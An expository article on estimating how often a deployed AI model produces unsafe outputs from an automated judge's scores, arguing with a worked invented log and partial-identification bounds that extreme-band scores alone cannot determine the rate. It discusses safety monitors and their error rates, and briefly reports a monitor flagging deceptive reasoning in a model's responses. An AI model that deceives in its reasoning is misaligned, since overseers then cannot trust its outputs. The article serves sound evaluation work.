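# Estimating Unsafe-Output Rates from Only the Extreme Scores of an Automated Judge

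## The task: an unsafe-output rate from logs that nobody has labelled

A company that runs an AI model usually keeps a log of the model's outputs, often with the messages that prompted them. Some outputs are unsafe, meaning that they violate a fixed written standard such as a content policy. The log's *unsafe rate* is the share of its outputs that are unsafe. A log of a million outputs is too long to check by hand, so developers use an *automated judge*, now usually a second language model with a prompt describing what to look for. The judge gives each output a score, and the statistical task is to estimate the unsafe rate from those scores.

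When the judge is reliable only at the ends of its scale, a very high score almost always means an unsafe output, a very low score almost always means a safe one, and a score in between is weak evidence either way. One possible approach is to discard the scores in between and estimate the rate from the rest, without any human labels.

### Why anyone wants the rate

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, the evaluator METR and others, separates two uses of automated judges on logs. One is flagging, where a hit on an output triggers some action. The other is research, where the scores become data for a claim about the model. Estimating an unsafe-output rate is research. A developer can use the rate to check whether a new model misbehaves more often than the one it replaces. Individual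 verdicts support that comparison only if the developer also knows how often they are wrong.

Scale is the other reason. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to disempower the user. The most common severe form, a conversation that could badly distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The same paper cites over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If each user had one conversation a week, a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 80,000 conversations a week. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise argues that even when a model passes as safe, harmful outputs can be rare for any one prompt and still occur once enough people use the model.

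Outsiders also care about the rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need evidence about how models behave in real use, but labs usually cannot share private conversations. An auditor may therefore see a published rate without the conversations used to estimate it.

### One published rate

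*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (June 2026), gives misbehaviour rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from its own ChatGPT traffic. The team drew about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 and had GPT-5 Thinking, a language model prompted as a grader, label the final assistant turn of each conversation for 20 categories. Per 100,000 turns, the grader marked 63.4 as harassment, 110.2 as disallowed sexual content and 3.7 as unsafe assistance with self-harm.

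The traffic came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excluded enterprise accounts, the API and conversations with file attachments. More important here, the figures are shares of turns that a grader flagged. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, defining every reported rate as the output of a fixed measurement procedure that may be imperfect.

This matters less for the study's main purpose, which was to test whether a simulation run before release could forecast what the same graders would find afterwards. Using the same graders for both makes the comparison fair. But a reader who wants to know how many turns were actually harassment needs more than the graders' results.

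### Why human labels are scarce

The obvious remedy is to have people read a random sample, but at low rates this takes a lot of reading. If the true self-harm rate were 3.7 per 100,000, a reader would go through about 27,000 turns, on average, for each unsafe one. According to Sheahan and Carroll, a failure needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

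One careful reader is enough to label a fairly objective property, but harmfulness is a matter of judgement, and Dubois and colleagues call for several raters, often with expertise in the subject. Even experts disagree, though. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated model responses in mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. "The true label" is therefore somewhat idealised, and means the answer that a careful, trusted human process would settle on under the written definition. Privacy limits labelling further, since a company may not want its staff reading users' conversations at all.

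Validation sets are therefore often tiny compared with the logs being classified. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its two classifiers against 194 usable conversations that one author had labelled by hand.

### How judges read logs now

Dubois and colleagues recommend that researchers first read a sample of transcripts, decide which signals they want to detect, write a rubric and try the judge on a small batch. Researchers then check the judge against human labels before using it on the whole log. In the guide's worked example, a judge that sorted transcripts into four kinds of refusal matched the human label on 99% of 400 samples. Refusals are easy to detect, though, so researchers should not expect the same level of agreement for harm.

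They recommend a validation sample that covers the whole range of the judge's confidence, including cases near the threshold. If a judge reports only its hits, they say people must also review a sample of what it did not report, because otherwise nobody will find its misses. They also warn that when judges score on a scale, their scores sometimes cluster at particular values, such as the two extremes.

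Developers now run judges on a very large scale, mostly for flagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced misalignment monitoring on all tool-using activity in the model's external deployment. The earlier *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives more detail on how well such a monitor works. The monitor assigned coding-agent transcripts a severity from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly looked at those scoring 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that people had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave a 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 that people had labelled borderline severity 3, it did so only 69% of the time. The samples are small, but one would expect almost any judge to be less reliable on borderline cases than on clear ones.

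### Terms

Each output has a *true label*, unsafe or safe, and a *judge score*, with higher scores meaning that the judge considers it more likely unsafe. An analyst picks two *cutoffs* on the score. Outputs at or above the upper cutoff form the *top band*, outputs at or below the lower cutoff form the *bottom band*, and everything between is the *middle band*. Three quantities then describe how the judge behaves at its extremes:

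- The *purity* of an extreme band is the share of its outputs whose true label is the one the band implies: unsafe at the top, safe at the bottom.
- *Tail sensitivity* is the share of all unsafe outputs in the log that land in the top band.
- The *tail false-positive rate* is the share of all safe outputs in the log that land in the top band.

The purity of the top band is the share of its outputs that are unsafe, while tail sensitivity is the share of all unsafe outputs that fall in that band. They are easy to confuse, which causes a lot of trouble, because a top band can be almost perfectly pure and still miss most of the unsafe outputs.

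### Why the flagged share is not the rate

Suppose a judge flags every output above some cutoff. Write $\pi$ for the unsafe rate. Flags come from two places, the unsafe outputs that the judge catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake, so

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \pi).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. It also holds with "unsafe" in place of "correct".

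Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are unsafe, and that they are scored by a judge that is good by most standards, with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. The judge flags 900 of the unsafe outputs and 1,980 of the 99,000 safe ones. The flagged share is therefore 2.88%, although the true unsafe rate is 1%, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong.

Whether the flagged share is too high or too low depends on the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that it is too high whenever the true rate is below the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For the judge above, that threshold is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. Serious misbehaviour in a deployed model is far rarer than that, so the flagged share from an ordinary judge at an ordinary cutoff will tend to be too high. OpenAI compares this to medical testing. If a disease affects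 one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

How much this matters in practice varies. One classifier in *How People Use ChatGPT* looked for conversations in which the user was mainly expressing something, rather than asking a question or wanting a task done. It found 78% of the true cases, but only 35% of the conversations it flagged were correct, so in the validation sample it flagged about 2.2 times (0.78 / 0.35) as many conversations as there were true cases. The study sensibly treats the classifier's estimate of the share of such conversations as a noisy upper bound.

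False positives and missed cases can also nearly cancel. According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card by the think tank AEI, a monitor flagged 2.1% of the model's responses for deceptive reasoning, 81% of its flags were right, and it caught 84% of true cases. If the 81% and 84% held on the same traffic, the true rate was about 2.0%. The close match is partly luck, because with sensitivity and false-positive rate fixed, the share of flags that are right falls as misbehaviour gets rarer. After a large drop in the rate, the errors would no longer nearly cancel.

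The rates in the GPT-5.4 study are so low that even a very small false-positive rate could distort them. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe turn in 1,600 would report about 63 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns on traffic that contained none. This example is not evidence that OpenAI's grader makes such errors, but it shows how precisely somebody would have to know its false-positive rate before treating 63.4 as a count of real harassment. Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\pi$.

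### The example log

An invented log of one million outputs, with the true labels on view, makes it possible to check any estimator against the right answer.

| Band | Outputs | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe share of band | Purity |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Top | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Middle | 95,000 | 4,200 | 90,800 | 4.4% | n/a |
| Bottom | 900,000 | 900 | 899,100 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
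| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% | n/a |

The unsafe rate is 1%. Tail sensitivity is 4,900 out of 10,000, or 49%. The tail false-positive rate is 100 out of 990,000, or about 0.0101%. In practice, an analyst would have only the column of outputs and any reasons to believe that the two extreme bands are nearly pure.

If we treat the top band as the flagged set, the formula gives 0.49 × 1% + 0.000101 × 99%, which is 0.5%, or half the true rate of 1%. A cutoff this strict adds very few false positives but misses 51% of the unsafe outputs, so the estimate is too low, whereas the 2.88% estimate was too high.

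### What a valid estimate has to deliver

An estimate of the rate should consist of a number close to the true rate and an interval with accurate coverage. If an analyst repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh data, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true rate.

The second requirement is the easiest for judge-based rates to break. For the 100,000 outputs, a textbook 95% interval around the flagged share runs from about 2.78% to 2.98%, far from the true rate of 1%. Collecting ten times as many outputs would only narrow the interval around the same wrong number. The error bars that Williams and colleagues draw on their GPT-5.4 rates are of this kind. They come from the sample size alone, so they account for chance in which conversations were sampled but not for the grader's mistakes. For harassment, one standard error on 700,000 turns is about 3 per 100,000, so the sampling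 error is small.

A valid interval must also account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Analysts usually estimate those rates from a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs with trusted human labels. Lee and colleagues show that once the log is very large, the interval's width depends almost entirely on the size of the calibration set. In one of their examples, with a much worse judge than the one above, an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 human labels. An interval that wide would be useless for a rate of around 1%, and human labels are already scarce.

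### The appeal of using only the extremes

It would be convenient if the judge's most confident scores could stand in for human labels. The idea comes from *Surrogate Aided Unsupervised Recovery of Sparse Signals in Single Index Models* (Chakrabortty, Neykov and colleagues, 2017), which was motivated by medical records. Establishing whether a patient has a disease is slow and expensive, but counting the diagnostic codes in the patient's file is free. The count is a poor guide for most patients, but a patient with a great many codes for a disease almost certainly has it, and a patient with none almost certainly does not. The method keeps only the patients at these two extremes, fills in their diagnoses from the count, and fits a model to them. The aim is to estimate, up to an unknown scale, how the disease depends on a patient's other characteristics. The method does not aim to estimate how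 common the disease is.

The same approach, with a judge score in place of the code count, suggests a *tail-only estimator* of the unsafe rate, which labels outputs in the extreme bands and leaves the middle unlabelled. In the example log, it would label the top 5,000 outputs unsafe and the bottom 900,000 safe. This yields 905,000 labels without human raters, and 904,000 of them are correct. Few teams of human raters could match that 99.9% accuracy on questions of harm. The discarded middle is less than a tenth of the log, but it contains 4,200 of the 10,000 unsafe outputs.

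## What it means for a judge to be reliable only at its extreme scores

Nearly all the labels taken from the extremes of the example log are correct because the log was built that way. An analyst with a real log has to assume something similar. Chakrabortty and colleagues state this assumption exactly and call it *extreme-tail surrogacy*.

### The assumption

Pick a small fraction $q$ and sort the log by judge score. Keep the lowest $q/2$ of the outputs and the highest $q/2$, and discard everything between. Label the bottom tail safe and the top tail unsafe. Write $e_q$ for the share of these labels that are wrong. The two tails are the same size, so

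$$e_q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{unsafe share of the bottom tail} + \text{safe share of the top tail}\right).$$

Extreme-tail surrogacy holds if there are positive constants $C$, $\nu$ and $q_0$ such that

$$e_q \le C q^{\nu} \quad \text{for every } q \le q_0.$$

The power $\nu$ sets how fast the errors must shrink toward zero as the tails narrow. Halving the tails halves the bound when $\nu = 1$, but when $\nu = 1/2$ the analyst has to cut the tails to a quarter of their size to halve it. The condition applies only to the tails, so the score may be worthless in the middle of the scale.

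This assumption is stronger than saying extreme scores are usually right, because the bound goes to zero as $q$ does. A judge whose highest scores were wrong 1% of the time, however extreme they got, would violate it, even though most analysts would be happy with that error rate.

The motivating case was rheumatoid arthritis in the records of the hospital network Partners HealthCare. Only 56% of patients with at least three diagnostic codes for the disease actually had it. The extreme scores were much more reliable. Experts had read the charts of 500 patients in a cohort of 44,014 to confirm or rule out the disease. From those 500, Chakrabortty and colleagues estimated a tail error of 2.5% at $q = 0.02$ and 5.3% at $q = 0.05$. The error falls as the tails narrow, as expected, and the two figures fit a power law with exponent $\nu$ of about 0.8. But some power law fits any two such points,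 and few of the 500 patients can have been in the tails, so this is weak evidence about smaller $q$.

Theory also suggests caution, because narrowing the tails may reduce the error only slowly. Chakrabortty and colleagues analyze a textbook case where the features are normally distributed, the score is a weighted sum of them plus noise, and the true label follows a logistic regression on another weighted sum. Their bound on the tail error shrinks like $e^{-cz}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a tail begins, which is slower than any power of $q$. Narrowing each tail from 1% of the data to 0.01% only moves $z$ from about 2.3 to 3.7. If $c = 1$, the error bound falls by a factor of four, whereas with $\nu = 1$ it would fall by a factor of 100.

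To get the power law back, they assume that the features predict the label more and more strongly as $q$ shrinks, and that the two weighted sums are highly correlated. For a judge, this would mean that its score depends on nearly the same mix of features as the true label does. That seems plausible for a good judge with a clear rubric, but it needs evidence, and extreme scores alone don't provide it.

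### Rare events and equal tails

The definition takes the same number of outputs from each end, which causes trouble when unsafe outputs are rare. The top tail is a share $q/2$ of the log. If the unsafe rate $\pi$ is smaller than that, there are not enough unsafe outputs to fill the tail, even if the judge ranks every one of them above every safe output. So

$$\text{purity of the top tail} \le \frac{\pi}{q/2} = \frac{2\pi}{q}.$$

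If $q = 0.02$ and the unsafe rate is 0.1%, at most 10% of the top tail can be unsafe, however good the judge is. In a log of a million outputs, the method would label 10,000 outputs unsafe when only 1,000 are.

The example log has an unsafe rate of 1%, so the ceiling is exactly 100% for $q = 0.02$. The actual purity is much lower. The top 10,000 outputs include the whole top band, which has 4,900 unsafe outputs, and 5,000 outputs from the middle band. If the score doesn't distinguish unsafe outputs from safe ones within the middle band, those 5,000 contain about 220 unsafe outputs, and the purity of the tail is 51%.

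The analyst can respond by choosing a smaller $q$, since extreme-tail surrogacy only has to hold below some $q_0$. But $q_0$ now has to be below about $2\pi$, and $\pi$ is the number the analyst is trying to find. The tails may also become tiny. Chakrabortty and colleagues consider about 100,000 records and $q = 0.01$, which leaves 1,000 records to work with. If the true rate of unsafe self-harm assistance in OpenAI's 700,000 conversations was the 3.7 per 100,000 that its grader flagged, the top tail could hold at most 26 turns before it had to include safe ones.

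Fixed cutoffs avoid the ceiling. If the analyst takes every output scoring at least 0.99, for example, the band can be very small if few outputs score that high, and the two extreme bands can differ in size. The example log uses fixed cutoffs, which put 0.5% of the outputs in the top band and 90% in the bottom band. Fixed cutoffs don't guarantee purity, though, because even a few false positives can outnumber the unsafe outputs when there are very few of them.

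A single error figure is no longer very informative when the bands are unequal. In the example log, 2% of the top band and 0.1% of the bottom band are mislabelled. These rates average 1.05%, but only 0.11% of all the labels from the extremes are wrong. Reporting the two purities separately is better. A high purity at the bottom is also less impressive than it looks. Outputs drawn at random from the example log would be 99% safe, so the bottom band's 99.9% purity is only a tenfold reduction in the rate of unsafe outputs.

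### Scores that pile up on a few values

An analyst can't always make a tail as narrow as desired, because many judges give large numbers of outputs the same score.

In the arthritis data, the two tails should have contained about 880 patients at $q = 0.02$, but the study kept 4,375. The lower cutoff was zero codes, so apparently every patient with no codes tied for the lowest score and was included. Raising $q$ to 0.05 added only 665 patients, about as many as the top tail alone would gain.

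Chakrabortty and colleagues define the tails by quantiles, which allows for discrete scores, but the assumption becomes very strict when scores tie at an extreme. Suppose that 5% of outputs share the highest possible score. For every $q$ below 0.1, the top tail is then the same set of outputs with the same error. The bound $Cq^{\nu}$ shrinks towards zero as $q$ does, so the assumption can hold only if that set contains no safe outputs. In practice, an analyst with such a judge has one top band and can't make it purer by narrowing it.

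Language-model judges often produce scores like this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two *guard models*, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. One reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the study allowed it to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. The other guard, which outputs only a label, had smoother scores and much better calibration.

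The smoother score usually comes from the probability that the model assigns to the word or letter giving its verdict, which isn't always available. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as a moderator and could record only its verdict and its stated confidence from 1 to 10, because the interface hides the probabilities. This gives an analyst at most ten levels of confidence for each verdict, and the model may use only a few of them.

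### Calibration over the whole scale

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that when it gives outputs a 70% chance of being unsafe, 70% of them are unsafe. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

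Neither calibration nor extreme-tail surrogacy implies the other. A perfectly calibrated judge might never assign an output more than a 70% probability of being unsafe, so at least 30% of the outputs in its top band would be safe. A judge can also be badly calibrated in the middle but right at both ends. Calibration at the extremes would help if the judge also gives scores near 0 and 1, but calibration error averaged over all bins may be weak evidence of either.

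Early calibration results for guard models were poor. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several guards made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, so an extreme score from one of them carried little information.

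Newer guards are somewhat better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. Its calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, which predicts the label directly.

Hu's study is more useful for log analysis because it separates harmful from benign content. It tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated guard models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The worst was Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the benign items and had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. In a log where 99% of outputs are safe, the error on benign items matters far more, and a confident "unsafe" from this model would be almost no evidence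 that an output is unsafe. These are mostly small models from 2024, so a developer's current judge should do better, but it is worth checking any judge's calibration separately on harmful and benign items.

Hu also tried temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides the model's log-odds by one fitted constant. It cut the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it doesn't change the order of the outputs. The 1% of outputs with the highest scores are the same 1% as before, and exactly as many of them are unsafe. Calibration can therefore improve sixfold while the purity of an equal-quantile tail doesn't change at all. (With a fixed cutoff the purity may change, because different outputs will clear it.)

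### Good ranking

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling doesn't affect it. But it is a poor measure of the top band's purity, because it averages over all pairs of outputs, while that purity depends on a very small number of safe ones.

A judge that gives the highest scores to 1% of safe outputs and ranks every unsafe output above the remaining safe ones has an excellent AUC of 0.99. But in a log with the same size and unsafe rate as the example log, it would rank 9,900 safe outputs above all 10,000 unsafe ones. The top 5,000 outputs would all be safe, so their purity would be zero.

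The example log's judge has a lower AUC, about 0.93 if its scores are uninformative within each band, but its top band is 98% pure. An analyst who picked a judge by AUC would therefore choose the wrong one.

This is an extreme, constructed example, but real guards can also rank differently on the two measures. LLaDA-Guard came close to the best guard in average ranking quality, but Lek and colleagues report that it made fewer confident mistakes, which are the mistakes that matter most for a tail-only estimator.

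### Agreement on the verdicts a judge does not withhold

Another common approach is to let the judge abstain. The analyst sets a confidence threshold, accepts the verdicts above it and measures how often they match human labels. This is close to keeping only the extremes, since a confident "unsafe" is a very high score and a confident "safe" a very low one. However, the agreement figure pools the two verdicts, and when harm is rare almost all accepted verdicts are "safe". If every output in the example log's top band were safe and the bottom band were unchanged, 5,900 of the 905,000 accepted verdicts would be wrong, but agreement would still be above 99%.

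A milder version of this appears in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies whether giving an AI agent a memory makes its responses less safe. A human annotator checked the verdicts of a judge built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 for 855 pairs of responses. In 91% of pairs, the judge and the human agreed on whether memory had caused the problem, and the judge caught all 81 true cases. But it also raised 80 false alarms, so about half of its flags were wrong despite the 91% agreement. The judge gave its verdicts without a confidence threshold, and a stricter rule might have removed many of the false alarms.

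In a study of story similarity, high confidence clearly went with high accuracy. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 100 sets of three stories and asked which of two candidates was closer to a reference story. Two people and GPT-5 judged each set and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-5 agreed with the human answers 81% of the time overall. Agreement was 92.8% on the 69 sets where GPT-5 gave its top confidence, and rose to between 94.6% and 97.0% where the human was confident too. At a confidence of 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance.

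This is the pattern one would hope for, with three qualifications. The figure that applies to a log of unlabelled outputs is 92.8%, not 97.0%, because nobody knows how confident a human would have been about them. More than two thirds of the sets received the top score, so it was not a narrow tail. The task was also a choice between two candidates, neither of which is rare in the way that unsafe outputs are.

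Results on other tasks are less encouraging. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses and aimed for 85% agreement with humans. One baseline used GPT-4's confidence without adjusting it and accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this baseline met the target in 0% of runs on two datasets, AlpacaEval and HH-RLHF, and in 13 to 36% of runs on two others. HH-RLHF is the closest of the four to safety, since its human preferences concern helpfulness and harmlessness.

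This baseline accepted more than 70% of the cases, so its failure doesn't show that the top 1% would have been unreliable. Jin and colleagues' plot of agreement against confidence for GPT-4 bears more directly on the extremes, because agreement did not always rise with confidence. If that happens near the end of the scale, narrowing the band can reduce agreement within it. They then trained a separate model to estimate confidence and set the threshold using 500 labelled examples. With the better of two combinations of judges, this method met the target in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval, but in only 51.6% on HH-RLHF.

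The link between confidence and agreement also seems to weaken as the task gets harder. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement when a judge picked the best of several summaries. On this measure, 0 is a perfect ordering and about 0.5 is random. For the model Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 0.14 with five candidate summaries to 0.34 with 20. A judge that only decides between safe and unsafe avoids this particular difficulty, but one that sorts outputs into many kinds of harm may not.

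On safety, Hu found that dropping the least confident verdicts lowered the error rate for every model, though by widely varying amounts. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are generally poor at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. So a top band could be very pure for violence but much less pure for bad financial advice. None of these studies measures the purity of the top and bottom bands in a real log, which a tail-only estimator depends on.

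### Checking an extreme band with labels

An analyst who is willing to pay for some human labels can test a judge's reliability instead of assuming it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) choose a confidence threshold using cases with known answers. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities to find the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. They accept verdicts only at a threshold where the bound is below a chosen limit. If the judge's confidence is below the threshold, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if its confidence is still too low. They tested the method on factual questions, not on safety, and their bound covers all accepted verdicts together.

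An analyst can apply the same bound to each extreme band separately. Suppose reviewers spend an afternoon or two reading 150 random outputs from the top band of the example log and find three safe ones. The 95% upper bound on the safe share is about 5%, so the analyst can be fairly confident that at least about 95% of the band is unsafe.

The bottom band is much harder to check. Only 0.1% of it is unsafe, so a random sample of 150 outputs would most likely contain no unsafe ones, and the upper bound on the band's unsafe rate would be about 2%. In a band of 900,000 outputs, that is roughly 18,000 unsafe outputs, nearly twice the number of unsafe outputs in the whole log.

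## What the extreme scores say about the rate on their own

Suppose an analyst has settled the question of purity, by whatever means, and knows that both extreme bands of a log are almost entirely what they appear to be. The tail-only argument then goes like this:

1. Nearly every output in the top band is unsafe.
2. Nearly every output in the bottom band is safe.
3. Therefore, counting the outputs in the two bands gives the unsafe rate.

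In the example log both premises are true and the conclusion is false. To see why, write $t$, $m$ and $b$ for the shares of the log in the top, middle and bottom bands, and $u_t$, $u_m$ and $u_b$ for the unsafe share of each band. Then

$$\pi = t\,u_t + m\,u_m + b\,u_b.$$

The analyst can count $t$, $m$ and $b$. Under the first premise, $u_t$ is near 1, and under the second, $u_b$ is near 0. Neither premise covers $u_m$, the unsafe fraction of the middle band, so the argument needs a third. Anyone who calculates a rate from the tails has assumed something about $u_m$, usually without saying so.

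### What the simple estimators take for granted

The simplest estimator divides the top count by the size of the whole log, which gives the 0.5% seen earlier. This is too low, mostly because it leaves out the unsafe outputs in the middle band. If there were none, the estimate would be about right. The top count of 5,000 includes 100 safe outputs and misses 900 unsafe ones in the bottom band and 4,200 in the middle, so the true count is 10,000.

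An analyst might instead discard the middle and divide by the size of the two extremes, which gives 5,000 / 905,000, or 0.55%. This assumes that the middle has the same unsafe share as the extremes combined. The 95,000 outputs in the middle are the ones the judge was unsure about, rather than a random sample, and 4.4% of them are unsafe, which is eight times 0.55%. Perfect human labels for both extremes would raise the estimate only to 0.64%, because the extremes contain 5,800 unsafe outputs.

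Chakrabortty and colleagues note that when the two tails are the same size, the average of their labels is exactly one half. Reading that average as the unsafe rate gives 50% for any log, whether the true rate is 0.01% or 20%.

All three estimates have very small error bars. The textbook 95% interval around 0.5% runs from about 0.486% to 0.514%, but the true rate is about 70 standard errors away. If the million outputs are the whole population, the top share has no sampling error, but it is still half the true rate.

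Survey researchers know this problem well. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two very large surveys with official vaccination figures and found that both consistently overestimated uptake. One of them, the Census Household Pulse, published intervals that allowed for its complicated design, but they missed the true figure in almost every wave. The paper calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which a larger biased sample produces a narrower interval around the wrong number.

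### Two logs that look the same

No estimator, however clever, can recover the unsafe-output rate from the extreme scores without some information about the outputs scored in the middle. Two invented logs are enough to prove this.

Suppose two logs match the example log in every score and in every true label in the extreme bands, but all the middle-band outputs are safe in the first log and unsafe in the second. The first log has 4,900 + 900 = 5,800 unsafe outputs, a rate of 0.58%. The second has 95,000 more, which makes its rate 10.08%. An analyst who sees all the scores but only the labels at the extremes has the same data in both cases. Any estimator must therefore return the same number for both logs, and that number will be wrong by at least 4.75 percentage points for one of them.

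Statisticians say the rate is not *identified*, meaning that the distribution of what the analyst can observe doesn't determine it. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, stresses that a larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't reduce an identification problem unless the researcher collects a different and better kind of data.

Valid confidence intervals must therefore be very wide. If each of the two logs is a random sample from a much larger stream of outputs, the extreme scores can't show which stream they came from. A procedure with 95% coverage must then include 0.58% in at least 95% of runs and 10.08% in at least 95% of runs, so it must include both in at least 90%. In those runs, the interval is at least 9.5 percentage points wide. The interval around 0.5% was 0.028 points wide.

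This argument adapts a result from *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026). The paper studies language models as yes-or-no classifiers without assuming, as this argument does, that some of the model's answers are reliable. Without that assumption, the answers might have nothing to do with the truth, so every rate from 0 to 100% fits the data. A valid 95% interval must then cover that entire range at least 90% of the time.

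One might object that nobody believes the middle band is entirely unsafe, or entirely safe. That's fair, but less extreme values also give very different rates:

| Unsafe share of the middle band | Unsafe outputs in the log | Unsafe rate |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 0% | 5,800 | 0.58% |
| 1% | 6,750 | 0.68% |
| 4.4% (the example log) | 10,000 | 1.00% |
| 10% | 15,300 | 1.53% |
| 50% | 53,300 | 5.33% |
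| 100% | 100,800 | 10.08% |

An unsafe share of either 1% or 10% among outputs with middle scores would be unsurprising, but 10% implies an overall rate more than twice as high. The analyst can't tell from the extreme scores which share is correct. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls assumptions about unobserved outcomes non-refutable because no observed outcome could contradict them.

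### Bounds on the rate

The analyst still knows that the rate is between 0.58% and 10.08%, since every row of the table falls within those limits. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when data narrow it to a range without determining its exact value.

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, worked out the basic bound for a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men and looked for them six months later to learn how many had found a home. They located 64, of whom 21 had one. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share of all the men who had was 21/106, or 20%. If all 42 had, it was 63/106, or 59%. Manski assumed nothing about why the men were missing, and the width of the range equals the share who were missing.

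The middle band plays the part of the missing men. If both extreme bands are perfectly pure, every output in the top band is unsafe, every output in the bottom band is safe, and the middle could be anything, so

$$t \le \pi \le t + m.$$

For the example log, the bounds are 0.5% and 10%. They are *sharp*, meaning no narrower range is justified without more information, because the rate could be exactly 0.5% or exactly 10%.

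Perfect purity is more than anyone should assume about a real judge. If the analyst knows the purities exactly, the bounds become

$$t\,u_t + b\,u_b \;\le\; \pi \;\le\; t\,u_t + b\,u_b + m,$$

or 0.58% to 10.08% in the example log, the rates of the two invented logs above. The width is still $m$. Knowing the purities moves the range without narrowing it.

More often the analyst will know only that each band is at least so pure. Write $\rho$ for the lowest plausible purity of the top band and $\lambda$ for that of the bottom band. Chen and colleagues show that

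$$\rho\,t \;\le\; \pi \;\le\; 1 - \lambda\,b.$$

The lower bound counts only the outputs in the top band that must be unsafe. The upper bound counts every output except those in the bottom band that must be safe. With $\rho$ = 98% and $\lambda$ = 99.9%, the unsafe rate is between 0.49% and 10.09%.

When unsafe outputs are rare, the range depends much more on $\lambda$ than on $\rho$. Lowering $\rho$ from 98% to 88% reduces the lower bound by only 0.05 percentage points, because the top band is so small. Lowering $\lambda$ by a single point raises the upper bound by 0.9 points, nearly as much as the true rate itself. Reading 150 random outputs from each band, as in the earlier check, would support a $\rho$ of about 95% and a $\lambda$ of about 98%. The range is then roughly 0.47% to 11.8%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold, since each has a 5% chance of failing. Chen and colleagues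 add that the analyst should fix the cutoffs before looking at the log, or correct for having tried several. Otherwise, the band that looks purest may look that way only by chance.

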